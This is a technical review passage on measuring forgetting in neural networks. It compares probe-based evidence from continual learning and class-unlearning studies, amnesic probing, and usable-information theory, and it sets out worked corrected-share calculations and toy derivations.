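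The 46.8% accuracy does not show retention without a comparison to a network that skipped the first task. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the other 90 classes probably accounts for a good part of the rest. The results for the early layers suggest this too. Probe accuracy on the first task rose from 64.5% to 66.7% in the first of the network's four blocks and from 64.0% to 66.3% in the second, even though the network was training only on other classes.

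Trivedi and Melwani recognise that a successful probe does not prove that knowledge has survived, and they offer two more pieces of evidence. One is that saved checkpoints still perform as well as before, but this would be true whatever happened to the final network. The other is that a new head on the frozen backbone reached 41.5%, which is the same kind of evidence as the probe. An output accuracy of exactly zero is also below chance for ten classes, so the head was most likely predicting over all 100 classes and always giving recent ones. A logit offset might reduce this bias.

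### What the lost features were worth

If the network can relearn general features from any task, losing task-specific features may seem to harm only the old task. Hess and colleagues tested this on the task they had held out. They measured *knowledge accumulation*, the rise in probe accuracy on an unseen task compared with an untrained network. Under plain fine-tuning, it reached 24.9 points by the end of the sequence.

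They compared this with an ensemble that could not forget, because it kept a copy of the network saved after every task. They computed each image's features with all the saved copies, joined them into one long vector, and trained a probe on these vectors. Each copy was the fine-tuned network at an earlier stage, so the ensemble contained only what the network had learned at some point.

The ensemble gained 36.5 points in total. Much of that gain came from the first task, which is the same for the ensemble and the fine-tuned network. After that task, accuracy on the unseen task improved by 27.4% for the ensemble and 9.3% for the fine-tuned network. Features learned for one task and then lost would evidently have helped with others.

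Joining 19 copies of a ResNet-18 gives vectors of 9,728 numbers instead of 512, and a longer vector can make classes easier to separate for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Hess and colleagues therefore reduced the vectors to 512 numbers by keeping only the directions in which they varied most. The reduced ensemble did slightly worse than the full one but still much better than the fine-tuned network.

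They conclude that forgetting slows the accumulation of knowledge. The experiment supports this for the quality of the features, but not for the speed of later training, because the fine-tuned network and the ensemble go through the same training. It does not show whether a single network that kept its old features would learn new tasks faster or better. The old features helped with unfamiliar classes, but on tasks that the network had just finished, the ensemble's average probe accuracy was only slightly higher, at 86.4% against 86.0%.

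An ensemble is also a better reference point than a network trained on all the data together, which many studies use as the upper limit. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided CIFAR-100 and a 100-class part of ImageNet at random into four equal portions, each with the same mix of classes, in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. A network trained on one portion after another had the lowest probe accuracy. An ensemble of its four checkpoints did better, and a single network trained at each stage on all the data so far did best. The ensemble included every checkpoint, so forgetting could not explain why it scored lower than the network trained on all the data so far.

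They attribute the deficit to never seeing the portions of the data together, and illustrate this with handwritten digits. One task was to separate odd from even digits in clean images, and the other was to separate small from large digits in noisy images. The test was to separate odd from even digits in noisy images. An ensemble that kept the features from both tasks did worse than a network trained on both at once, because learning to handle noise in one task did not carry over to the other. The gap in accuracy between a jointly trained network and a sequentially trained one therefore overstates forgetting.

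### Why the studies disagree

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions. Davari and colleagues and Hess and colleagues both found that the features got slightly worse in absolute terms. A network can show such a small drop and still have lost nearly everything it learned from a task, if that task added little in the first place. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer work as evidence that forgetting does occur in the features but is harder to detect and quantify there.

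One factual disagreement remains. Anthes and colleagues found that refitted accuracy stayed above its level before the network trained on the task, while Hess and colleagues found that it returned nearly to that level, except for the earliest tasks. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Anthes and colleagues | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Four-layer convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
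| Start of the sequence | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Random weights |
| Later tasks | Ten tasks of ten classes from CIFAR-100 | 19 tasks of five classes from MiniImageNet |
| Reported scores | Average over tasks | Each task separately |
| Comparison | Accuracy before the task | Accuracy before the task, and a network that skipped it |

The way Anthes and colleagues averaged their curves may matter more than it seems. They first aligned the curves for the ten tasks at the point where the network learned each one. Only the first task has nine others after it, and only the first two have at least eight. The later part of the averaged curve therefore comes from early tasks, for which the network seemed to retain the most in the experiment by Hess and colleagues. Training on CIFAR-10 beforehand should weaken this effect, since the network would already have learned many general features.

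The networks may also forget at different rates. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, applied the absolute measure to the first of 50 small tasks, in networks with nine blocks of layers. The drop in probe accuracy grew for about ten tasks and then levelled off. The drop was larger and came sooner in later blocks, and came more slowly in wider networks.

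Kim and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far features can drift, after allowing for any linear change, and this limit follows the same pattern. These results suggest that the last layer of a ResNet-18 would lose more than that of a four-layer network of similar width. Their study did not include a network that skipped the first task, so it shows how the drop varies but not how much knowledge specific to that task remained.

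Pretraining is a less convincing explanation. Hess and colleagues also started a ResNet-18 from weights trained on all of ImageNet, which covers nearly the same kinds of images as MiniImageNet. The network had high probe accuracy before the sequence began, but it soon lost this advantage, and the usual gains and losses followed. They suggest that the network could not relearn such general features from the small tasks once training had overwritten them. Their experiment used far more pretraining than CIFAR-10 provides, though on a different network.

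The dataset cannot be the whole explanation either. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the probe experiment on Seq-CIFAR100, a sequence of tasks made from the same 100 classes of photographs that Anthes and colleagues had used. They trained a ResNet-18 with plain stochastic gradient descent and averaged five runs. Probe accuracy on the fifth task rose when the network trained on it, then quickly fell back to its earlier level. This matched the result of Hess and colleagues, not that of Anthes and colleagues.

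Kozal and colleagues also scored the probe on training images that a network usually classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. Accuracy on these images rose and fell in the same way, without showing a lasting trace of the fifth task. Probes could also classify many of them using features from other tasks. The probe had trained on the same images and may have memorised some of them, so these scores are weaker evidence about the backbone than the scores on test images.

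Network depth and the method of averaging are the most likely remaining explanations, but none of these studies varied them one at a time. Repeating the experiment by Anthes and colleagues without one of the tasks would show whether the accuracy that remained depended on training on that task.

Hess and colleagues therefore have the stronger case on whether a network keeps what it learned from a particular task, at least for image networks trained from random weights without protection against forgetting. Their control tests this directly, and the replication on CIFAR-100 is consistent with their relative measure. Davari and colleagues addressed the more practical question of whether a new head could restore most of the old accuracy, and found that it often could.

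## Why high probe accuracy need not mean retained knowledge

Hess and colleagues use a control network trained on every task but one, which takes a lot of computation because each omitted task requires a new network. Researchers in *machine unlearning* routinely train such networks. They try to change a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, for example because the people in the photographs have withdrawn their consent. In *class unlearning*, the network has to forget one or more whole classes. Researchers usually compare the result with a network retrained from scratch without those classes, which serves as a never-trained control.

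### A class that disappears only from the output

Gao and colleagues removed classes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and from a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They compared seven methods:

- *Fine-tuning* continues training on the remaining classes only, as in ordinary continual learning.
- *Random-label* training gives each image of the unwanted class a random label from the other classes.
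- *SalUn* also uses random labels but updates only the weights that matter most for the unwanted class.
- *NegGrad+* raises the loss on the unwanted class and lowers it on the others.
- *SCRUB* trains a copy of the network to disagree with the original on the unwanted class and agree with it elsewhere.
- *UNSIR* trains on artificial noise that maximises the loss for the unwanted class, then repairs the damage with images of the other classes.
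- *SVD* involves no training. It estimates which directions in the activations distinguish the unwanted class and suppresses them.

After each treatment, Gao and colleagues froze the backbone, trained a probe on images of all the classes, including the removed one, and scored it on test images. They also computed nearest-class-mean accuracy. They ran the single-class CIFAR-10 experiment ten times, removing a different class each time.

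The unlearning method SalUn reduced output accuracy on the removed class to 0%, but a probe still scored 92.6%, compared with 94.0% in the original network. Gao and colleagues conclude that many unlearning methods suppress the class in the output but leave it in the features.

Their explanation is readout misalignment. Work on neural collapse found that in a fully trained network, each weight vector in the head points in the same direction as its class mean. After unlearning, this still held for the remaining classes, but the removed class's weight vector pointed well away from its class mean.

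A short derivation shows how this could happen without any change in the features. Suppose that all training images of class k have exactly the features μₖ, that the K class means have length 1, and that they spread out at equal angles around their common centre. Suppose also that training with the NegGrad objective, plus a penalty on large weights, changes only the head. Gao and colleagues prove that the best weights for the removed class k and for any other class i are then

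wₖ = −(1 − γ) μₖ

wᵢ ∝ α μᵢ + β μₖ

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. If class k is aeroplanes, the features of an aeroplane point in exactly the opposite direction to the aeroplane weights. Every other class has weights at a smaller angle to those features, so a head that chooses the class by angle never answers "aeroplane". The aeroplanes still sit at μₖ, as far from the other classes as before.

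To check that changing the head is enough, Gao and colleagues reran all seven methods with the backbone frozen. For one CIFAR-10 class, every method cut output accuracy on the removed class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the other nine classes between 93.1% and 94.5%. Because the backbone was unchanged, a probe would have scored 94% on the removed class.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) had already used this trick to show that some tests were weak, in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*. They froze the backbone and trained a new head to copy the original network's logits, with the logit of the unwanted class set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds, which was 30 to 60 times faster than the five established methods they compared it with. Its result was also the closest to a retrained network's on a membership inference attack, a common test that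 uses a network's outputs to infer whether it was trained on particular images.

Misalignment does not explain every method's results, though. The derivation assumes fixed features, but the features clearly changed when Gao and colleagues ran NegGrad+ on the whole network, since probe accuracy on the removed class fell from 94.0% to 67.1%.

### The corrected share

The network trained without the class necessarily had an output accuracy of 0% on it, but a probe on its features scored 77.4%. The backbone had learned only from the other nine classes. Features that separate ships from birds evidently also help identify aeroplanes, and the probe learned the rest from labelled images. A probe could therefore reach most of SalUn's 92.6% even if the network had never trained on the class. Random-label control tasks would not detect this, because they test what a probe can memorise, not where the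 features came from.

A simple correction is to measure how much of the gap between the control and the original network is left:

corrected share = (probe accuracy after unlearning − control) / (original − control)

For SalUn, this is

(92.57 − 77.35) / (94.02 − 77.35) = 15.22 / 16.67 = 91%

A share of 100% means the probe does as well as it does on the original network, and 0% means it does only as well as on a network that never trained on the class. Jeon and colleagues build their unlearning index the same way, but with estimates of mutual information instead of accuracies. The exclusion baseline used in continual learning is only the numerator of this share, a difference in percentage points.

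The table gives mean accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class, with the corrected shares calculated from it.

| Network | Output | Probe | NCM | Share, probe | Share, NCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Never trained on the class | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.7% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 74% | 91% |
| Random-label | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 91% | 71% |
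| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 91% | 99% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% | 48% | 33% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% | −15% | 18% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% | −62% | 11% |
| SVD | 0% | 61.8% | 34.5% | −93% | −27% |

For SalUn and random-label training, the correction supports the conclusion that the features retained information about the class. SalUn's 91% has a standard error of roughly 9 points because results differ across the ten classes, so the network may have kept the entire gain.

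Comparing SCRUB and NegGrad+ with a control network that never saw the class changes the conclusion about both. Gao and colleagues count them among the methods that leave the features highly discriminative. Probe accuracy is 75% for SCRUB and 67% for NegGrad+, while output accuracy is zero, but the same probe does at least as well on the control. SCRUB is 2.6 points below the control, which is within the statistical error, and NegGrad+ is 10.3 points below, about five standard errors.

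A negative share means that unlearning also damaged features that the network would have learned from the other classes anyway. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning and treat it as a fault, because an unlearned network should be indistinguishable from a retrained one, but Gao and colleagues treat a score below the control as an improvement. They propose variants of five methods in which the head's weights are always the current class means, so that training cannot make a class seem forgotten just by misaligning the head. The UNSIR variant lowered probe accuracy to 31.2%, a corrected share of −277%.

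On one CIFAR-10 class, only three of the five variants scored below the retrained network, although the paper reports that these variants consistently did. The variants of random-label training and SalUn scored 85.7% and 84.7%, above the retrained network's 77.4%, and their output accuracy on the removed class was still around 80%.

### When the probe and NCM disagree

NegGrad+ has a corrected share of −62% with the probe and 11% with NCM. Its features are therefore worse than those of a network that never saw the class when measured with the probe, but slightly better when measured with NCM. Chance is unlikely to explain this disagreement, since the NCM score is also about three standard errors from its control.

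Part of the reason is that accuracy on a single class depends on how readily a classifier predicts that class. A probe that predicts "aeroplane" more often gets more aeroplanes right and more birds and ships wrong. In the control network, the probe scored 77.4% on the removed class and 90.5% on the other nine, while NCM scored 47.1% and 93.3%. Their averages over all ten classes are almost equal, at 89.2% and 88.7%, but they differ by 30 points on the removed class, which is the only one used to calculate the corrected share.

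For NegGrad+, the same calculation reverses the signs of both differences from the control. Over all ten classes, its probe accuracy is 89.6%, slightly above the control's 89.2%, and its NCM accuracy is 87.4%, below the control's 88.7%. The −62% therefore does not establish that its features hold less information about the removed class than the control's do. As with logit offsets, accuracy on the removed class needs to be reported beside accuracy on the other classes. Plotting one against the other for every possible offset to the probe's logits would remove the dependence on the choice of offset.

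### When the corrected share breaks down

On a single CIFAR-100 class, a probe scored 85.2% in the control networks, which had never seen the class, and 75.0% in the original networks, which had trained on it. The denominator of the corrected share, original accuracy minus control accuracy, is then negative. The results make no sense, because a lower probe accuracy gives a higher share. SalUn gets a share of 73% with a probe accuracy of 77.8%, and NegGrad+ gets 176% with an accuracy of 67.2%.

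These averages cover only five classes with 100 test images each, and accuracy varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of 11.6 points for the original networks and 5.9 for the controls. The probe's tendency to choose the new class may matter here too. In the control, images of the 99 familiar classes probably form tight clusters, so a probe can assign much of the remaining space to the unfamiliar class without misclassifying many images from the others. Whatever the cause, training on the class produced no measurable gain, so the share cannot measure how much of that gain was lost.

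Pretraining can also remove the gap. Gao and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. When they left one class out of the fine-tuning, a probe scored 97.7% on it, against 98.2% with the class included. This difference is too small to divide by. The control is also not a true never-trained network, because ImageNet contains many photographs of aeroplanes, ships and dogs. The comparison shows that fine-tuning on the class added almost nothing, but it does not measure what the network learned about the class in pretraining.

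Removing several classes at once widens the gap, because the control has fewer related classes to learn from. On CIFAR-100, for example, each group of ten removed classes was made up of two whole families of similar classes. The table gives the corrected share of probe accuracy for the methods that greatly reduced output accuracy in all three settings.

| | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
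|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, original | 94.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Probe accuracy, control | 67.3% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Share after random-label | 86% | 74% | 77% |
| Share after SalUn | 84% | 78% | 73% |
| Share after UNSIR | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| Share after SCRUB | 41% | 40% | 74% |
| Share after NegGrad+ | 25% | 9% | 68% |

All the shares are now positive, and on Tiny-ImageNet they are all above two-thirds. These results support Gao and colleagues' main claim better than the single-class results do. They also show that a method's score depends heavily on the dataset and the number of classes removed, so a share measured in one setting is a poor guide to the share in another.

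Even a large positive share may include something other than retention. After random-label training on one CIFAR-100 class, NCM accuracy on that class was 87.2%, higher than the original network's 75.0%. SalUn, which also uses random labels, reached 85.6%. This is possibly because random labels push all images of the class towards the same output, one that favours no class. The network has to recognise aeroplanes as a group to produce that output for them and not for ships, so the unlearning procedure may sharpen the features it should remove. With five classes, the rise could still be chance, but it is a reason for caution about treating all accuracy above the control as left over from the original training.

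### A control that scores 45%

*Erased, but Not Gone* repeats the comparison on CIFAR-10, also with a ResNet-18. A probe on the retrained network, which serves as the control, recognised 45.1% of the removed class, compared with 77.4% in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The original network scored 98.2%, so the gap between the two networks was 53 points instead of 17.

A wide gap makes retention easier to detect. SCRUB scored 46.0%, a corrected share of 2%, which is close to the control, as Gao and colleagues also found. Amnesiac and SSD, which they did not test, scored 74.7% and 70.2%, for corrected shares of 56% and 47%. POUR-P, which changes only the features of the last hidden layer, scored 83.4%, a corrected share of 72%. If the control had scored 77.4% here as well, Amnesiac and SSD would both have fallen below it.

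Several differences between the two experiments could matter, but most do not explain a control score that is 32 points lower:

- *The class.* The newer experiment removed only aeroplanes, while Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes. Their control scores had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between classes, so an unusually hard class could account for only a small part of the difference.
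- *Pretraining.* The networks in the newer experiment started from weights trained on CIFAR-100. More varied training should make a new class easier to separate, which would raise the control's score.
- *The images scored.* The paper defines the removed and remaining sets as parts of the training data, and its accuracies of over 98% are typical of training images. The probe had trained on the same images, which should also raise its score.

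A more likely cause is how the probe was fitted. It was trained for only ten passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. Stopping this early acts like a strong penalty on large weights. On the retrained network, the nine familiar classes already form compact, well-separated clusters, which a probe can separate with small weights, and the probe scored 98.3% on them. An unfamiliar class is likely to be spread out between the clusters, and separating it takes larger weights and more training.

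The probe scored 45.1% on the images it was trained on, which suggests that it had not finished fitting. If so, more training would raise the control's score much more than the original network's, and the corrected shares would change. Training both probes to convergence on the same networks and measuring their accuracy on new test images would show how much of the difference comes from how the probes were fitted.

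The control and the altered network need the same probe and the same tuning procedure. Using identical settings for both is not enough, because an underfitted probe does worse on classes that are separable only along weak directions. A class the control was not trained on is more likely to be one of these than a class on which a network has trained.

### Comparing with a population of retrained networks

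Two networks retrained without a class also differ from each other, because they start from different random weights and see the images in a different order. To account for this, *Erased, but Not Gone* trains ten networks without aeroplanes and compares their features using six measures. Four use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images. The other two compare the directions in which unlearning and retraining move the average feature vector.

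For each measure, the values for pairs of retrained networks give a range of normal variation. The test draws ten retrained networks at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and recomputes the range each time. If an altered network falls outside the range in at least 95% of the draws, it counts as different from the retrained networks. If it falls outside in at most 5%, it counts as showing no difference, and anything in between is inconclusive. An eleventh retrained network, kept aside as a check, showed no difference on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth.

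SCRUB differed from retraining on all six measures, although its probe accuracy was within a point of the control's. On aeroplane images, its average CKA with the retrained networks was 0.52, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 between pairs of retrained networks. On the other nine classes, SCRUB moved the average feature vector in a direction that had a cosine similarity of −0.28 with the direction of retraining, compared with 0.44 to 0.65 between pairs of retrained networks. Five of the other six methods also differed from retraining on every measure, and the sixth, POUR-P, differed on four.

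The test shows only that unlearning produced a different network from retraining. The difference may come from retained knowledge, general damage or another arrangement of equally good features, so it is not evidence that the network remembers the class. For example, UNSIR's CKA on aeroplane images was only 0.02, the lowest of all, because UNSIR had badly damaged the network, leaving its output accuracy on the remaining classes at 27.6%. The paper itself concludes only that the unlearned networks are inconsistent with retraining.

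The same design would suit the probe better than it suits CKA. Fitting the probe on each of the ten controls would give a range of scores for networks that never trained on the class, and a score above that range would be evidence of retention. *Erased, but Not Gone* gives only one probe score for retraining, so we can't tell whether SCRUB's 0.9-point lead is larger than the normal variation.

### Readable information and used information

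A network may retain what it learned about a class but not use it in any of its answers. The corrected share concerns only where the readable information came from. Language model researchers have developed separate tests of whether a network uses the information it contains.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports the experiments that Belinkov cites, in which verb tense, subject number or object number was constant in training. Probes predicted these properties about as well as they did in networks whose task depended on them. This held even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so the information did not depend on pretrained vectors.

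Belinkov writes in his review that a network can learn a property incidentally. For example, a probe can read verb tense from a network that represents words distinctly, because verbs in different tenses are different words.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by deleting a property from the features and measuring how the network's predictions changed. To delete it, they trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions that the probe relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the new features are

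h′ = h − (h · w) w

which have no component along w. They then trained a new probe on the altered features, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe could do no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called *iterative nullspace projection*.

Removing any set of directions may harm the network, so they removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also supplied the correct value of the property alongside the altered features and retrained the final layer. If performance recovered, the deletion had probably removed little besides the property.

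They applied this to BERT, a language model with 768 features per word. With nothing deleted, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
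| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing, but deleting this information did not make word prediction worse. Deleting part-of-speech information made word prediction much worse, and did far more damage than deleting random directions. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion was close to zero, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

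The result for grammatical relations is weak. Deleting them removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. Supplying the correct relation restored word prediction accuracy to only 73.8%, so the deletion had also removed other useful information.

The result for phrase boundaries depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, BERT predicted it with 57.7% accuracy. Deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy to 56.9%, and deleting information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions instead left it at 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a hidden word.

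In other experiments, probes did identify information the network uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's predictions of whether a verb should be singular or plural. A probe's success therefore does not show whether the network uses the information, and only an intervention can show this.

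### Removing one direction is not enough

Many researchers remove only the one direction that a probe found, which is simpler than iterative projection. They conclude that the network needs the information if its accuracy drops, and that it does not if accuracy stays the same. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information usually remains after the direction is removed.

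Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as the features (y, y), and a probe reads the first. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second feature just as accurately. If the network's later layers use the first feature, the network's accuracy collapses even though the information remains. If they use the second, its accuracy does not change, even though the network depends completely on y.

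Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on sequences. One task was to track how deeply brackets were nested, and another was to track whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. In a transformer trained on the bracket task, removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe was still 100% accurate. In a Mamba network, which has a different architecture, trained on the odd-or-even task, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after refitting. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, network and random seed, the refitted probe was within 2 percentage points of the original accuracy.

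Removing directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, reversed the apparent result on two of the three tasks: the odd-or-even task and one on combining rearrangements of three objects. Removing one direction had lowered accuracy by no more than 4.9%, which looked like evidence that the networks did not need the information. After repeated removal, nine of ten combinations of task and network lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 4%.

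The tenth combination, Mamba on the odd-or-even task, lost 46% on average, but the loss varied widely between seeds. For one seed, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the network still solved the task as well as before. This is the study's clearest case of information that a probe can read at a layer but the network does not need there. Finding it required refitting the probe to confirm that the deletion had worked.

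Deletion was often incomplete. On the bracket task, new probes still beat chance after 100 of the 128 directions were removed, and removing 100 random directions was also very damaging. Jiang therefore compared the networks after 32 removals. At that point the transformer had lost 83% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 4% when random directions were removed. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions. Even complete deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, so a network might still use the same information in a nonlinear form.

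A network that has lost an old class at the output can still use information about that class in a way that makes the correct answer less likely. In Gao and colleagues' derivation, the head gives the aeroplane direction a negative weight in the aeroplane logit and a positive weight in the others. Deleting that direction would change the network's outputs for photographs of aeroplanes, so an amnesic test would show that the network uses the information. A useful test would therefore record which outputs change, and whether they move toward or away from the correct class, as well as whether accuracy falls.

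Information that a network does not use may still be recoverable. In the earlier sketch of cats and dogs, an amnesic test would correctly show that the network does not use the coordinate that still separates the two classes after the turn. But a new head could use that coordinate to restore full accuracy, as long as it had not been deleted.

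## Why a fall after recalibration is weak evidence of forgetting

When a network does worse on an old task than it once did, researchers may freeze the backbone and refit the readout. If accuracy rises but stays below its level just after the network learned the task, they often conclude that the network has lost some information about the task, because otherwise the new readout would have restored the original accuracy.

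A fall in accuracy after recalibration shows forgetting only if several further assumptions hold. The new readout must be able to use the information in its current form. Both readouts must be fitted equally well on the same classes, and their scores must differ by more than chance. The lost accuracy must also have depended on something the network learned from the old task, since useful features can come from other sources.

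### A fall with no loss of information

The first assumption fails in a small example. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single feature, and an old task has two classes, each with two equally common kinds of image. The two kinds in class A have the values −2 and −1, and the two kinds in class B have the values 1 and 2. Later training swaps two of these values, so images that had −1 now have 1, and images that had 1 now have −1.

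| | Class A | Class B | Best linear threshold | NCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% |
| After the swap | −2 and 1 | −1 and 2 | 75% | 50% |

The classes now alternate along the line, so any single threshold gets at least one of the four values wrong. NCM gets two wrong. The class means have moved to −0.5 and 0.5, so the boundary between them is still 0, and one value from each class lies on the wrong side.

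Yet each value still identifies its class. A four-entry lookup table would classify every image correctly, and so would the score x³ − 2.25x, which is negative for both class A values and positive for both class B values. If training swapped the two values back, the threshold would reach 100% accuracy again, even if the network had seen no more images from the old task.

A fitted probe can even be less accurate than the best threshold, because it minimises cross-entropy and not the number of errors. In this example the two classes are mirror images, so the best fit puts the boundary at 0 and the probe scores 50%. Two standard readouts would then score at chance even though the features identify every class perfectly.

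The derivation by Gu and colleagues showed that an invertible linear change could not have this effect on a linear probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two networks have linear heads that produce identical logits, their features differ only by such a change, plus a shift if the heads have constants. The proof requires the head to have at least as many independent weight vectors as there are features. A language model with tens of thousands of possible next words can meet this condition, but an image network with 512 features and ten classes cannot. The theorem also does not apply to two checkpoints with different outputs, so it does not guarantee that later training changes old-class features linearly.

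Lee and Kondor also show that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the simple families of probes that can still express the same scores after any linear change and shift. Linear probes have degree 1. The swap needs degree 3, because a quadratic score changes sign at most twice and would still get one value wrong. On a task about agreement between different parts of a text, a degree-2 probe beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of ROC-AUC across several sizes of the Pythia language model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar, where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

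### Usable information

The swap did change something, but mutual information does not register it, because the feature carries 1 bit about the class both before and after. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that does. They choose a set V of permitted classifiers and find the lowest expected cross-entropy that any of them can reach:

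H_V(Y | Z) = lowest value of E[−log₂ f(y | z)] over all classifiers f in V

The *V-information*, or usable information, is the reduction in cross-entropy that the features make possible:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y) is the lowest cross-entropy achievable without access to the features. If V contains every possible classifier, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear softmax classifiers, V-information is the number of bits that a linear probe can use.

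Before the swap, a linear classifier with large enough weights gets as close to zero cross-entropy as desired, so the linearly usable information is 1 bit. After the swap, the best linear classifier gives class B the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wz)), and its average cross-entropy is

½ [log₂(1 + exp(−2w)) + log₂(1 + exp(w))]

This is lowest at w ≈ 0.42, where it equals 0.93 bits. The linearly usable information has fallen to 0.07 bits, while the total is still 1 bit. If V includes cubic classifiers, the usable information has not changed either.

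Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decryption makes the message usable without adding mutual information. Training can do the reverse, making information about old classes harder to use without removing it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that features can carry a lot of information about a label in a nonlinear form that a linear predictor can hardly use.

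A fall after refitting is therefore good evidence for a narrower claim, that this kind of readout can now use less information about the old classes. That loss matters as much as any other to an engineer who plans to replace only the head. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats its own measurements as relative to the decoder, not as estimates of total information.

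A larger probe might find what a linear one missed, but it needs more labels to do so reliably. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from N labelled examples typically has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error takes about four times as many images. The error also grows with the richness of V, the set of classifiers.

### Other causes of a fall

The table lists changes that can alter a refitted score while the network keeps what it learned from the old task.

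| Cause | Linear probe | NCM |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear rearrangement of the features | Usually down, sometimes up | Usually down, sometimes up |
| Stretching or shearing | No change if well fitted | Up or down |
| Too few images for recalibration | Down if the later features need more labels | Down if the class means become less precise |
| Poor tuning of the probe | Down if the settings suit only the earlier features | Does not apply |
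| Smaller features | Down if the penalty stays fixed | No change if all features shrink equally |
| More classes to choose from | Down | Down |
| Classes never trained together | Down in comparisons across tasks | Down in comparisons across tasks |
| Sampling noise | Up or down | Up or down |
| Loss of general features learned elsewhere | Down | Down |

Most of these effects lower the score, partly because training on the old task arranges the features to suit a linear head. The checkpoint just after that training is therefore close to the best case for a linear readout, and a later change in the arrangement can lower the score more than it can raise it. Stretching, as in the shear example, makes the NCM score misleading in the same way, because the classes start out as compact clusters.

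A probe also needs few labelled images to separate compact clusters. If the clusters later spread out, it needs more images to find the same boundary, so a small sample exaggerates the fall in accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that a small sample can badly mislead a readout. They fitted linear discriminant analysis to features from Tiny-ImageNet, estimating the class means and shared covariance from only the old images that the network had been rehearsing. The new classifier was less accurate than the network's own uncorrected head. The features of the rehearsed images had unusually long class means and varied in too few directions, so they did not represent their classes well.

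Two linear readouts of the same features can differ by several points. Trivedi and Melwani report 46.8% for a probe on the last hidden layer of their final network and 41.5% for a new linear head on the same layer. Because both classifiers receive the same features, differences in fitting are a more likely explanation than the one they suggest, which is interference from combining features from all the layers. The 5.3-point gap is more than a third of the 14.8-point fall that they attribute to the features.

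The size of the features matters because of the penalty on large weights. Suppose later training multiplies every feature by s. The weights W/s then give the same logits as W did before, but the penalty changes from ‖W‖²/(2Cn) to

‖W‖² / (2Cs²n)

Multiplying the features by s therefore has the same effect as multiplying C by s². If the features shrink to a quarter of their size, a probe with C = 10 behaves like one with C = 0.625. Standardising the features cancels this effect when the features of all classes shrink together, but not when a probe covers old and new classes and only the old classes' features have shrunk, because the new classes then largely determine the standard deviations.

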